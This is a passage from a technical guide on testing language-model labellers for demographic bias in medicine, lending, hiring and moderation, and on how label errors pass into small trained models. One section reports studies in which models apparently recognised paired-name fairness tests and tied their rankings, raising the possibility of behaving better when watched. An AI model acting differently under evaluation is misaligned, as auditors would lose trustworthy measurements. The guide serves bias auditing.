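The largest of these tests in emergency medicine is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

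According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, all nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that nonclinical details like these occasionally changed the triage priority as well as the recommended tests and treatments. More urgent treatment is not always better for the patient, because unnecessary invasive procedures carry risks.

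Lee and colleagues, who compared language models with three sets of triage labels, also ran a paired-profile test. They gave seven models from 2024 and early 2025 the records of about 190 emergency patients, each in 12 versions that combined two sexes with six racial groups. The models rated urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). For the same symptoms, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and white men 3.05.

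Lee and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusion that every model showed significant bias and that white men consistently came last. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant difference by sex, by race or by the two combined. White men came last in only three of the seven models, and in one of those they tied with Asian men. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before answering cut the difference between Native Hawaiian women and white men to about a quarter of a level. With that prompt, differences by race were no longer significant in the two Claude models but remained significant in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

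Clinicians in the United States tend to err in the opposite direction, giving minority patients less treatment for pain than white patients. Young and Matthews looked for that pattern in models in November 2026, testing pain treatment rather than triage, and did not find it. In the larger of their two experiments, 17 models in 24 configurations rated patients' pain and decided whether to give opioids, with race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study, and the few that were significant after correction within one model favoured Black patients.

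The result is firmer for pain ratings than for opioids. Every average difference in pain ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and 237 of the 238 differences on cases written by a clinician were within a quarter of a point. For opioids, the smaller experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. White male patients, the reference group, got the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. A hospital that picked its labelling model on cost alone could change the labels of all its patients far more than any detected bias would.

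### Why the audits disagree

The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. In hiring, the gap changed direction between older and newer models on the same test, and an older study of pain treatment that did find differences used GPT-2 and GPT-3. But age can't explain all of it, because Llama 3.1 8B favoured different groups in two of the audits. In hiring, it favoured Black names by 3.0 percentage points, more than any other model in Gao and colleagues' panel. In Cook and Kazinnik's mortgage test, it recommended higher rates for Black applicants, whether the prompt stated race or only named a university. An organisation therefore can't rely on an audit of the same model on a different task.

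The size of the gap also depends on how the prompt signals race. Names changed GPT-4 Turbo's answers only 15% to 29% as much as a stated race did. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, so the lending figure comparable to their null result is GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3-point gap for names, not its 8.5-point gap for stated race. Cook and Kazinnik replaced the applicant's race with the name of a university, either a historically Black one or one where less than 1% of students are Black. This narrowed the gap in all five models when the prompt contained the financial details. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways.

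Changing other parts of the prompt can reverse a racial gap. Command R recommended rates 0.97 percentage points lower for Black applicants when the prompt gave only a credit score and race, but 0.23 points higher when Cook and Kazinnik added income, debts and other details. With the short prompt, another model, Mistral, favoured Black applicants by 0.37 points when assigned the role of a Black loan officer and white applicants by 0.31 points when assigned the role of a white one. But two paraphrases of Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring prompt made no detectable difference.

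Loan data usually sit in a table, and someone has to turn each row into text before a language model can read it. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this for loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, from lists of fields ("sex: female") to full sentences about the applicant. The choice of format changed both the accuracy of ten open models and the difference between qualified men's and qualified women's chances of approval.

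The evidence on accuracy is stronger than the evidence on differences between the sexes. Each test set had only about 120 to 290 applicants, and a program that answered at random produced a difference of 0.38 between the sexes on the German data. The largest difference for any language model in the standard layout was 0.17. Still, the layout is easy to hold constant, and a lender that uses different layouts for testing and labelling has not tested the prompt that produces its labels.

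Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In a fresh session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had answered earlier and asked what each request was for. When a request contained four applications that were identical except for the names, the models described it in their own words as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They had also ranked all four candidates equal every time. But they gave the same ties when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the results don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

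Vohra and Ravikiran then disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality. When asked an open question about the purpose, the models now called it a fairness test only 2% of the time. When given a list of possible purposes, they picked fairness for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of sets that contained no contrast between groups, so the list itself seems to have suggested the answer. With single applications, which most resemble a labelling run, no model identified the task as a fairness test unprompted. Recognition is therefore probably a minor problem for a name-based test with one case per request. It is harder to dismiss when the prompt explicitly states race, as Claude 3 Opus's objections show.

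### What a clean result allows an organisation to claim

A clean result supports only the claim that changing this signal altered the labels by less than the test could detect, with this version of the model, this prompt and these settings, on cases like these. The claim should specify the settings because they can change the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models on a hiring task with reasoning switched on, an advantage of 0.075 rating points for Black names fell to 0.009.

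To claim that treatment is equal, the organisation has to decide in advance on the largest gap it would accept, then show that the plausible range of the true gap lies entirely inside that margin. Failing to find a gap is not enough. Vohra and Ravikiran met this standard for rankings in hiring, but only after adding 12,000 more ranked applications. They could then show that any penalty for Black names was at most 0.052 positions, inside their margin of 0.067. The size of the margin is a value judgment, which is easier to make when the margin is stated as a number of people. For a group of 100,000 applicants, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 500 extra refusals.

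A paired-profile test can show whether a model treats groups alike, but not how often the model is wrong. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* reports that one setting of GPT-5 identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted to hospital. The hospital had not recorded ethnicity, so nobody could check whether the errors affected some ethnic groups more than others.

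Paired profiles also don't detect differences that are already in the files. In a second dataset of 1,000 approved mortgages with real credit scores, Bowen and colleagues left race out of the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo still suggested interest rates 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers on average. A paired test on race would have missed this gap because the prompt did not mention race. After adjustment for credit scores and other risk factors, the gap fell to about 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Whether the larger gap is acceptable depends on whether the lender can justify using those risk factors. When the prompt did state the borrower's real race, the average gap rose to 0.68 points, and a significant part of it remained after the same adjustment. Black and white borrowers in this sample fell behind on payments at similar rates, so repayment did not justify those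 higher interest rates.

That result is a good reason to leave names, race and sex out of the labelling prompt whenever the rule does not need them. Some signals will remain, such as a city, a university or, in free text, a dialect. The paired test should then concentrate on those. The tester should also count refusals and unusable answers separately for each group. The small model needs its own test because its inputs differ and its outputs may depend on signals that had little effect on the labelling model.

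## Testing the labelling model on content moderation

Content moderation often lacks a standard as simple as that of a paired-profile test, in which two applicants who differ only in race should get the same label. Informed people can apply the same policy to the same post and reach different verdicts, so part of what a labelling model passes on is a viewpoint rather than an error.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured how common such disagreement is. They collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders, all living in the United States, rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about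 Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

Existing tools, including OpenAI's moderation service and its o4-mini model, matched the members' verdicts on 63.6% of posts on average. That is a poor result, because about 40% of the posts in the dataset count as toxic, so a program that called every post harmless would have matched on roughly 60%.

### Telling a viewpoint from an error

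To separate the two, a tester can compare the labelling model's verdicts on a human-labelled sample with the written policy, with the majority of raters, and with the raters from each group that the posts concern. This works only if the sample records each rater's verdict separately.

| What the comparison finds | What the label probably is |
|---|---|
| A clause plainly covers the post, and the label contradicts it | An error |
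| The policy is unclear, and almost no rater chose the model's label | Probably an error |
| The policy is unclear, the raters are split, and the model sides with some of them | A viewpoint |
| The policy is unclear, and the model agrees with most raters but not with those from the group concerned | The viewpoint of people outside the group |

The majority view among raters depends on who the raters are. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

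Members of the same group also disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and female raters to judge 100 posts each. The posts contained slurs that some members of the raters' communities have reclaimed and use about themselves with pride or affection. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The raters came from networks of AI researchers and had no training for the task, so other samples might agree more. Still, three raters from a group cannot represent the views of all its members.

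Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate how much of a model's disagreement with the reference labels comes from ambiguity in the task. Two new people label the sample using the model's instructions. If they differ from the reference labels at rate h and the model differs at rate m, the method attributes this share of cases to ambiguity:

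m × h / (h + m)

The formula attributes the rest of m to the model. With h at 20% and m at 30%, ambiguity accounts for 12 percentage points and the model for 18. This seems to penalise the model too heavily, because if both rates are 20%, the formula still attributes 10 points to a model that did no worse than the people. Reporting m beside h avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues tested the method on educational texts, not on moderation.

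### How far labelling models differ

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Four were general language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three were dedicated moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. Most of the sentences attached a hateful phrase to one of 125 groups, sometimes with a call to action. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for these sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's tool to 0.94 for Mistral's.

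Those scores exaggerate the disagreement somewhat because the systems use different thresholds. OpenAI's tool flags a sentence that scores above about 0.40, and Mistral's flags one that scores above about 0.63. Fasching and Lelkes also had no human verdicts for comparison, so their figures cannot show which system is right.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real comments that people had already rated. Models and people answered the same ten questions, which ranged from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. The analysis used this equation:

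log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = h − d − s − t_k

P_k is the probability that a rater picks answer k, where higher answers indicate more hate. The other terms are the comment's hatefulness (h), the question's difficulty (d), the rater's threshold for calling a comment hateful (s) and the size of the step between the two answers (t_k). Because s is a separate term, the equation distinguishes a strict rater from one who happened to see worse comments.

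All nine models had a lower bar than the median human, so they flagged more readily. The bar was −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from the same company. The difference of 0.58 means GPT-OSS had about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less. Question order also affected at least the four weakest of the nine models, which flagged significantly less when the list began with genocide instead of sentiment.

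The threshold for flagging comments also varied with the group targeted, which an average strictness figure would not show. Sachdeva and Boudol found a significant shift in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group they tested. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general threshold predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

These models agreed with one another more than people did. On whether a comment is hate speech, alpha was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among the human raters. Yet the models matched the median human answer least well on this question. A builder who accepts a label because several language models agree on it may therefore be recording a viewpoint that the models share. The contrast with Fasching and Lelkes' results may come partly from the prompts, since Sachdeva and Boudol gave every model the same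 definition of hate speech and Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave none.

Much smaller models can differ in the direction of their errors. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, audited three open models with 7 billion parameters for *social-desirability bias*, a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable instead of the most accurate one. On 500 tweets, of which human raters had marked 43% as hate speech, the models did as follows:

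| Model | False negative rate | False positive rate | Share labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr flagged exactly the right number of tweets as hateful, but only because it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones. A tester who checked only the total would have accepted a model that got 27% of the tweets wrong. When labelling offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. Kotte suspects that the further training each model received explains the differences, but the models also differ in other ways. None of the four prompts Kotte tried, including one that stressed safety and fairness, fixed the errors across all three models.

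### One post, three apparent rules

Suppose a platform bans posts that disparage people because of race, religion or another protected trait. A user writes "All ___ are great people", with an anti-Black slur in the blank. Fasching and Lelkes had the systems score sentences like this without showing them this policy, so the verdicts below are inferred from the scores.

| System | Likely verdict | Rule it seems to apply | Weakness of the rule |
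|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Remove (scores of 0.86 to 1.00) | A slur disparages people whatever the rest of the sentence means | Removes affectionate uses within the group |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Allow (0.02 to 0.14) | The meaning of the whole sentence decides | Allows abuse phrased as praise |
| Mistral's moderation tool | Remove | Naming the group in a charged way is enough | Removes harmless sentences about some groups |

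Claude and Mistral's tool classify this post the same way, so we can't tell from it alone whether their rules differ. The researchers also tested a sentence that praised white nationalists without using a slur. Mistral's tool gave it scores above 0.99, and OpenAI's gave it 0.02. A tester can look for a model's rule in the same way, by changing the slur, the sentiment or the group one at a time.

The comparison also distinguishes a difference in viewpoint from an error. Claude and OpenAI's tool differ in viewpoint on the slur, because the policy does not specify whether a slur is disparaging in itself and the raters in Chance and colleagues' study barely agreed about posts containing the anti-Black slur. Removing the praise of white nationalists would be an error under this policy, because the sentence disparages nobody. The platform might still want to ban it under a separate rule on extremism.

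Newer models seem to follow a different pattern. Sachdeva and Boudol examined the comments on which models and people disagreed most. They concluded that the models tend to call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near a mention of an identity group, but interpret the more severe questions literally. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. Two of the nine models called it dehumanizing, compared with 65% of the human raters.

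### Dialect, language and region

Some early evidence that moderation labels can be unfair concerned dialect. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets, which human raters had labelled, were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Raters called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 paper in *Nature*, which *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites, reported covert racism in language models' decisions about people who use African American English, though these decisions were not labels for posts.

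A later test did cover labels. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that signalling the speaker's identity could change a language model's verdict on whether a post was hateful. The share of changed verdicts varied between ethnic groups, and larger models were more stable. An earlier version (2024) describes the two signals as a plain statement of who was speaking and a rewrite of the post in a dialect by a small language model. Such a rewrite can also alter the post's meaning or tone, so a changed verdict does not always prove bias against the dialect.

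*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that models showed stronger stereotypes when the prompt said someone spoke a dialect than when the text was written in it. The study did not test moderation, and there is little direct evidence on how the newest models label posts in African American English. A platform should therefore test the labelling model on posts written by its own dialect-speaking users.

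Language-model labels can be poor in languages other than English. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students gave each comment one of six labels by majority vote. The researchers then tested 17 models, from GPT-3.5 to models of early 2025, against these labels. Several large models, including GPT-4o mini, had F1 scores below 45%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, and 100% is perfect.

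Part of the problem was the set of labels, which included both "offensive" and "harmful". Accuracy improved when Hasan and colleagues used fewer labels, and it improved most when they dropped "offensive". Larger models were not reliably better, although the evidence for this is uneven. One DeepSeek model's reported F1 is about 44% in the main test but above 75% in a test of different prompts, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

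The researchers also assigned the models roles. Changing GPT-3.5's role from "journalist" to "not journalist" changed 31% of its labels. Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, changed under 1% of its labels when its role changed from "female" to "not female". These are different pairs of roles, so the figures can't be used to rank the two models.

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work at the online-safety company Tuteliq, tested how well five open systems could distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones that looked similar. They ran the test in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

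The evidence of a regional slant within English is weaker. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with raters from around the world. When the models were profiled on three of the study's four datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were the least similar to every model and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were the most similar. The difference was modest, with about 22% of these men and 29% of these women among the quarter of raters closest to the model. When the models were profiled on the fourth dataset, which these raters had labelled themselves, the least similar group varied between models. Lai and colleagues suspect a bias in the text that all the models learned from. But the near-identical results for all four models could also mean that the measure barely depends on the model.

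### Political slant

Kotte's audit included 280 tweets about abortion. Human raters marked 189 of them (67.5%) as opposed to it. Zephyr marked only 78 that way, and the other two models marked 123 each. All three used the neutral label too often. With Mistral, the share marked as opposed ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt. A small model trained on these labels would learn from fewer examples of opposition to abortion. But because opposition was the majority view in this dataset, the test cannot show whether the models understate conservative opinions or all strong ones.

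Fasching and Lelkes' scores suggest political bias in both directions. All six systems for which they give both figures scored attacks on "woke people" lower than otherwise identical attacks on Christians. OpenAI's tool gave averages of 0.42 for attacks on "woke people" and 0.81 for those on Christians. But Mistral's tool gave praise of "alt-right members" an average of 0.96, while GPT-4o gave it 0.00. Praise of "commies" averaged below 0.04 across the systems.

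The first result suggests weaker protection for a group associated with the left, and the second suggests that one tool restricts praise of a group on the right. Neither result isolates political slant, because many policies protect religion but not ideology, and "alt-right" can refer to racist movements that a platform has good reason to treat differently. A better test would use supporters of two mainstream parties and the platform's own policy text.

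### What a builder can do about disputed posts

The simplest option is for a platform to tighten its policy by adding that a slur breaks the rule even in a friendly sentence, which makes the label easy to check. But this takes a side in the dispute, and people who have reclaimed the word lose their posts. An exception for members of the group is fairer to them, but the text of a post often does not show who wrote it. A clearer policy also may not change the labels enough. Sachdeva and Boudol's models had a definition of hate speech in the prompt and still applied the term more broadly than people did.

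Another option is to keep several viewpoints as separate labels, such as the share of women and the share of men who would call a post toxic. The small model then learns a score for each group, and the platform decides how to combine them. Actual raters can supply these shares, or a language model can estimate them. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) includes a prompt for estimating the percentage of a demographic group that would rate a comment as toxic. A model can learn one group's view. Suvarna and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on group members' labels, and it outperformed o4-mini by 5.5% on those labels.

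But a language model's percentage may reflect a stereotype of the group, so it needs checking against what real members say. Averages also hide the disagreement within groups that Chance and colleagues found. The platform still has to remove the post or leave it up, so if 70% of women and 40% of men object, someone has to decide whose view counts for more.

The platform can instead send disputed posts to people. Lai and colleagues suggest choosing the reviewers whose judgments the model is least likely to reproduce. This costs more, and it depends on finding the disputed posts. Checking where labelling models disagree will miss every post to which they give the same mistaken or one-sided label. The model's confidence is an imperfect guide too. Lai and colleagues found that when models chose a label that no human rater had chosen, the larger models were more confident in it than the smaller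 ones. A system that accepts confident labels automatically, as TikTok's does for simpler subjects, could let such labels through. The platform should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the posts on which the models are confident and agree.

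## How label errors reach the small model

Some of a platform's labels will be wrong even after careful testing. Training averages the labels of similar cases into a score, so the small model does not copy each error individually. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Either step can shrink or enlarge an error, and a little algebra helps predict which will happen.

### From wrong labels to a shifted threshold

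Take all the posts that look the same to the small model, for example because they contain the same words from its vocabulary. Let p be the share of these posts that really break the platform's rule, a the labelling model's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. The labelling model answers yes to a fraction 1 − b of the posts that break the rule and to a fraction a of the rest, so the share of "yes" labels is

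q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

The small model learns q, because training moves its score for a set of identical-looking posts towards their average label. If the platform removes posts that score above 0.5, it removes those for which q > 0.5. Solving for p gives

p > (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

The right-hand side is the *effective threshold*, the true probability of a violation above which the platform removes a post. With perfect labels it is 0.5. With a false positive rate of 20% and no false negatives, it falls to 0.375, so the platform removes some posts that are more likely harmless than not. If the labels instead have a false negative rate of 20% and no false positives, the threshold rises to 0.625.

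*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives the classic proof that the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its threshold, provided the error rates a and b depend only on the true label and add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the labelling model flags violations and harmless posts equally often, so its labels carry no information. If a and b are equal, their effects on the threshold cancel. At 30% each, the effective threshold is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5, the same as with perfect labels.

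### Two groups with different false positive rates

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, and 200 posts in each group break the rule. The labelling model misses 10% of the violations in both groups, but wrongly flags 5% of group A's harmless posts and 15% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations labelled "yes" | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless posts labelled "yes" | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
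| Share of all posts labelled "yes" | 22% | 30% |
| Share of "yes" labels that are wrong | 18% | 40% |
| Effective threshold, if the small model can tell the groups apart | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A post with a 50% chance of breaking the rule stays up if it comes from group A and comes down if it comes from group B. If the small model cannot distinguish the groups, it learns from labels whose false positive rate averages 10%, and the effective threshold is 0.50 for both groups.

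The shift in thresholds is small compared with the gap in the labels. The platform treats the groups differently only when the true probability lies between 0.47 and 0.53, and few posts will fall in that range if the small model separates violations from harmless posts well. But this result holds only if the labelling model's errors are spread evenly over each group's harmless posts, and a language model's errors tend to cluster on particular words and topics.

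### How a threshold erases or completes an error

The algebra also works for each kind of post separately, using that kind's error rates. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the formula for q with error rates that vary from case to case.

For a phrase that is always harmless, p is 0 and q equals a. If the labelling model wrongly flags the phrase 30% of the time, the small model learns a score of 0.3, which is below the threshold, so it never flags the phrase. If the labelling model wrongly flags it 80% of the time, the small model learns a score of 0.8, which is above the threshold, so it always flags the phrase. Similarly, if the labelling model misses a coded insult 60% of the time, the small model misses it every time.

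Group B's 120 wrong labels could therefore have very different consequences:

| Where the 120 wrong labels fall | Labelling model's false positive rate | Small model's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| On 400 harmless posts with a phrase it mislabels 30% of the time | 15% | 0% |
| On 150 harmless posts with a phrase it mislabels 80% of the time | 15% | 19% |

An audit that reports only the labelling model's average error rate cannot distinguish these cases. Measuring how often the small model agrees with its labels is misleading here, because it agrees with 70% of the labels on the first phrase, where all its decisions are right, and 80% on the second, where they are all wrong.

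Whether a label error counts as random depends partly on which patterns the small model can learn. A language model usually gives the same text the same label, so when it mislabels 30% of the posts containing a phrase, other words in those posts probably caused the errors. A logistic regression on word counts may be too simple to learn which combinations of words did so, and it then learns the phrase's usual, correct label. A compact text encoder might learn those combinations and reproduce the errors. Replacing a simple small model with a better one could therefore bring the errors back.

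Hard labels can make an error worse by discarding the labelling model's uncertainty. If the labelling model gives every harmless post with a certain phrase a 0.6 probability of being harmful, all of those posts get the hard label "yes", and the small model learns to score them close to 1. A platform that removes posts scoring above 0.75 would then take them down. With soft labels, the small model would learn a score of 0.6 and the posts would stay up.

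### Other thresholds, and scores used for ranking

An organisation that considers one kind of mistake worse than the other will not use a threshold of 0.5. For a threshold c on the score, the effective threshold is (c − a) / (1 − a − b). In the two-group example this gives:

| Threshold on the score | Effective threshold, group A | Effective threshold, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | None: every post comes down |
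| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Low thresholds are the most vulnerable to false positives in the labels. At a threshold of 0.10, the platform removes everything group B writes, because even a certainly harmless post from that group has a 15% chance of a "yes" label. The threshold in the earlier triage example was 0.05, because missing an urgent patient was 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the labelling model wrongly marked more than 5% of non-urgent patients as urgent, whatever their symptoms, a small model trained on its hard labels would mark every patient as urgent.

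Menon and colleagues prove that equal error rates for positives and negatives leave the decision unchanged only at a threshold of 0.5. If 20% of positives are labelled negative and 20% of negatives are labelled positive, a threshold of 0.25 on the model's score is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.08 on the true probability of a positive.

Some organisations use the scores only to rank cases, for example to decide which posts a moderator reads first. If a and b are the same for every post, q rises with p, so the order stays correct. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows that a builder can optimise the AUC, the usual measure of ranking, without knowing the error rates.

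The ranking can be wrong when error rates differ between groups. A post from group B with a 21% chance of breaking the rule gets a score of 0.308, while one from group A with a 30% chance gets 0.305, so the moderator reads the group B post first even though it is less likely to break the rule. When two posts are equally likely to break the rule, the one from group B ranks higher at every true probability below 1.

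Errors can also change the ranking within a group. Menon and colleagues show that the ranking is preserved if errors are most common on borderline cases and become rarer as cases get clearer, provided that false negatives do not become more common relative to false positives as p rises. The ranking fails in another of their examples, where the error rate is half of p, so the labelling model makes the most errors on the most likely violations. A post with a true probability of 0.90 then gets a score of 0.54 and ranks below a post with a true probability of 0.75, which gets 0.56. Both scores are above 0.5, so a platform that removes posts at that threshold would still make the right decisions.

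### When the small model does not fit the labels well

All of this assumes that the small model's scores come close to q, which requires many labelled examples of each kind of case and a model flexible enough to represent the pattern. Menon and colleagues warn that their result for the 0.5 threshold may not hold for restricted models, such as linear ones. They cite a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that common ways of training linear classifiers can produce classifiers no better than guessing, even when the label errors are completely random. The proof uses specially constructed data, but it covers logistic regression.

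Label errors can do more damage when the training set is small. In theory, a model should still get clear-cut cases right when 40% of the labels are wrong, because the right answer still has the other 60%. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this on 2,818 short messages, such as support requests, that a language model had written and labelled. When they replaced 40% of the labels with random wrong answers, the accuracy of a logistic regression fell by 19.5 points, from 85.9% to 66.4%. When they instead replaced each of those labels with the answer most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 35.1 points. Random errors do less damage because they are split among several wrong answers, so the right answer has a larger lead over each. Both drops are much larger than the theory predicts for clear-cut cases, probably because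 the training set had only about 30 to 130 messages for each possible answer.

### How a deleted group field comes back

Suppose engineers have deleted the group field from the small model's inputs. A dialect word that has nothing to do with breaking the rule appears in 60% of group B's posts and 10% of group A's, so it acts as a proxy for the group. Six out of seven posts containing the word come from group B. The labelling model wrongly flags 13.6% of the harmless posts that contain the word and 8.1% of those that do not. Training therefore gives the word a positive weight, which in a logistic regression with no other inputs raises the odds of a "yes" by about 25%.

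Many words, place names and turns of phrase may together identify the group almost perfectly, even if each is a weak clue by itself. The small model can then reproduce the full difference in the labels, which is 52% higher odds of a "yes" for group B. An engineer who inspected the weights would find small weights on many ordinary words and no group field.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the mechanism in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They trained image-recognition networks to sort pictures into two classes, after inverting the colours of more pictures in one class than in the other. The networks used inversion to choose a class, even though it does not change what a picture shows and no separate input marked which pictures were inverted. Unless the imbalance was absent or almost total, the difference between inverted and normal pictures was generally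 larger in the networks' decisions than in the labels.

The labels in that experiment were correct, and the bias came from which pictures the researchers inverted. Training works the same way when the bias comes from wrong labels, because the algorithm has no other information about what is true. But colour inversion is far easier to detect than most signs of race or sex, so the size of the effect may be different for those.

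### Which errors more labels can remove

A small model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Menon and colleagues switched the labels on 27% of a set of handwritten zeros and nines, choosing ambiguous digits more often than clear ones. A simple linear model trained on these labels still classified 90% of new digits correctly. When 44% of the labels were wrong, its accuracy fell to 62%.

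In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain that a student model corrects its teacher's mistakes when it cannot copy them without making additional errors. For example, a word-count model may be unable to reproduce one odd label without also getting hundreds of similar posts wrong. Their theory concerns strong students with weaker teachers, but the small models in this field usually learn from much stronger teachers, so only the intuition applies to them.

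Extra labels make random errors less harmful. If the labelling model mislabels a harmless phrase 30% of the time and the phrase appears in only ten training posts, there is about a 5% chance that most of the labels are wrong. With 100 posts, the chance is far below 0.01%.

But extra labels do not help with systematic errors. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express this with an approximate formula that they take from earlier work by Heskes:

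expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the set of true probabilities of each answer, P_S is the set in the labelling model's labels, and P̂ is the set the small model learned. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. E is the average over the training sets the builder might have drawn.

KL(P ‖ P_S) is the labelling model's own error. It does not depend on the number of labels, so the total cannot fall below it. E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)] is the error from learning the labels imperfectly, and it shrinks as the training set grows. Suppose the labelling model flags a harmless phrase 80% of the time. The small model's score for that phrase would typically be within about 0.04 of 0.80 with 100 examples, and within about 0.004 with 10,000. The extra labels bring the score closer to 0.80, which is still wrong because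 the phrase is harmless. Lu and Smith attribute the early plateau in their own classifiers' performance to the labelling model's systematic errors.

The formula measures errors in probabilities, not in decisions, so it does not contradict the result with the digits. If the labelling model flags a harmless phrase 30% of the time, more labels will not bring the small model's score down from 0.3 to the true value of 0. Its decision at a threshold of 0.5 is still right every time. The error does matter to an organisation that needs accurate probabilities, for example to set loan prices.

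### How limited capacity can blur or enlarge a gap

A small model that cannot detect a pattern cannot reproduce the errors tied to it, but it can spread their effect across other cases. In the two-group example, a model that cannot distinguish the groups has an effective threshold of 0.50 for everyone, which spreads the labelling model's harshness towards group B across both groups. This is better for group B, whose threshold would otherwise be 0.47, and worse for group A, whose threshold would otherwise be 0.53.

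A small model that can detect little except the group can turn a small gap in the labels into a much larger one. Suppose the model can detect only a post's dialect, which identifies the group perfectly. It gives every post from group A a score of 0.22 and every post from group B a score of 0.30, which are the shares of "yes" labels in each group. If the platform removes posts that score above 0.5, it removes nothing and the gap disappears. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 removes all of group B's posts and none of group A's, so a gap of 8 percentage points in the labels becomes a gap of 100 in removals.

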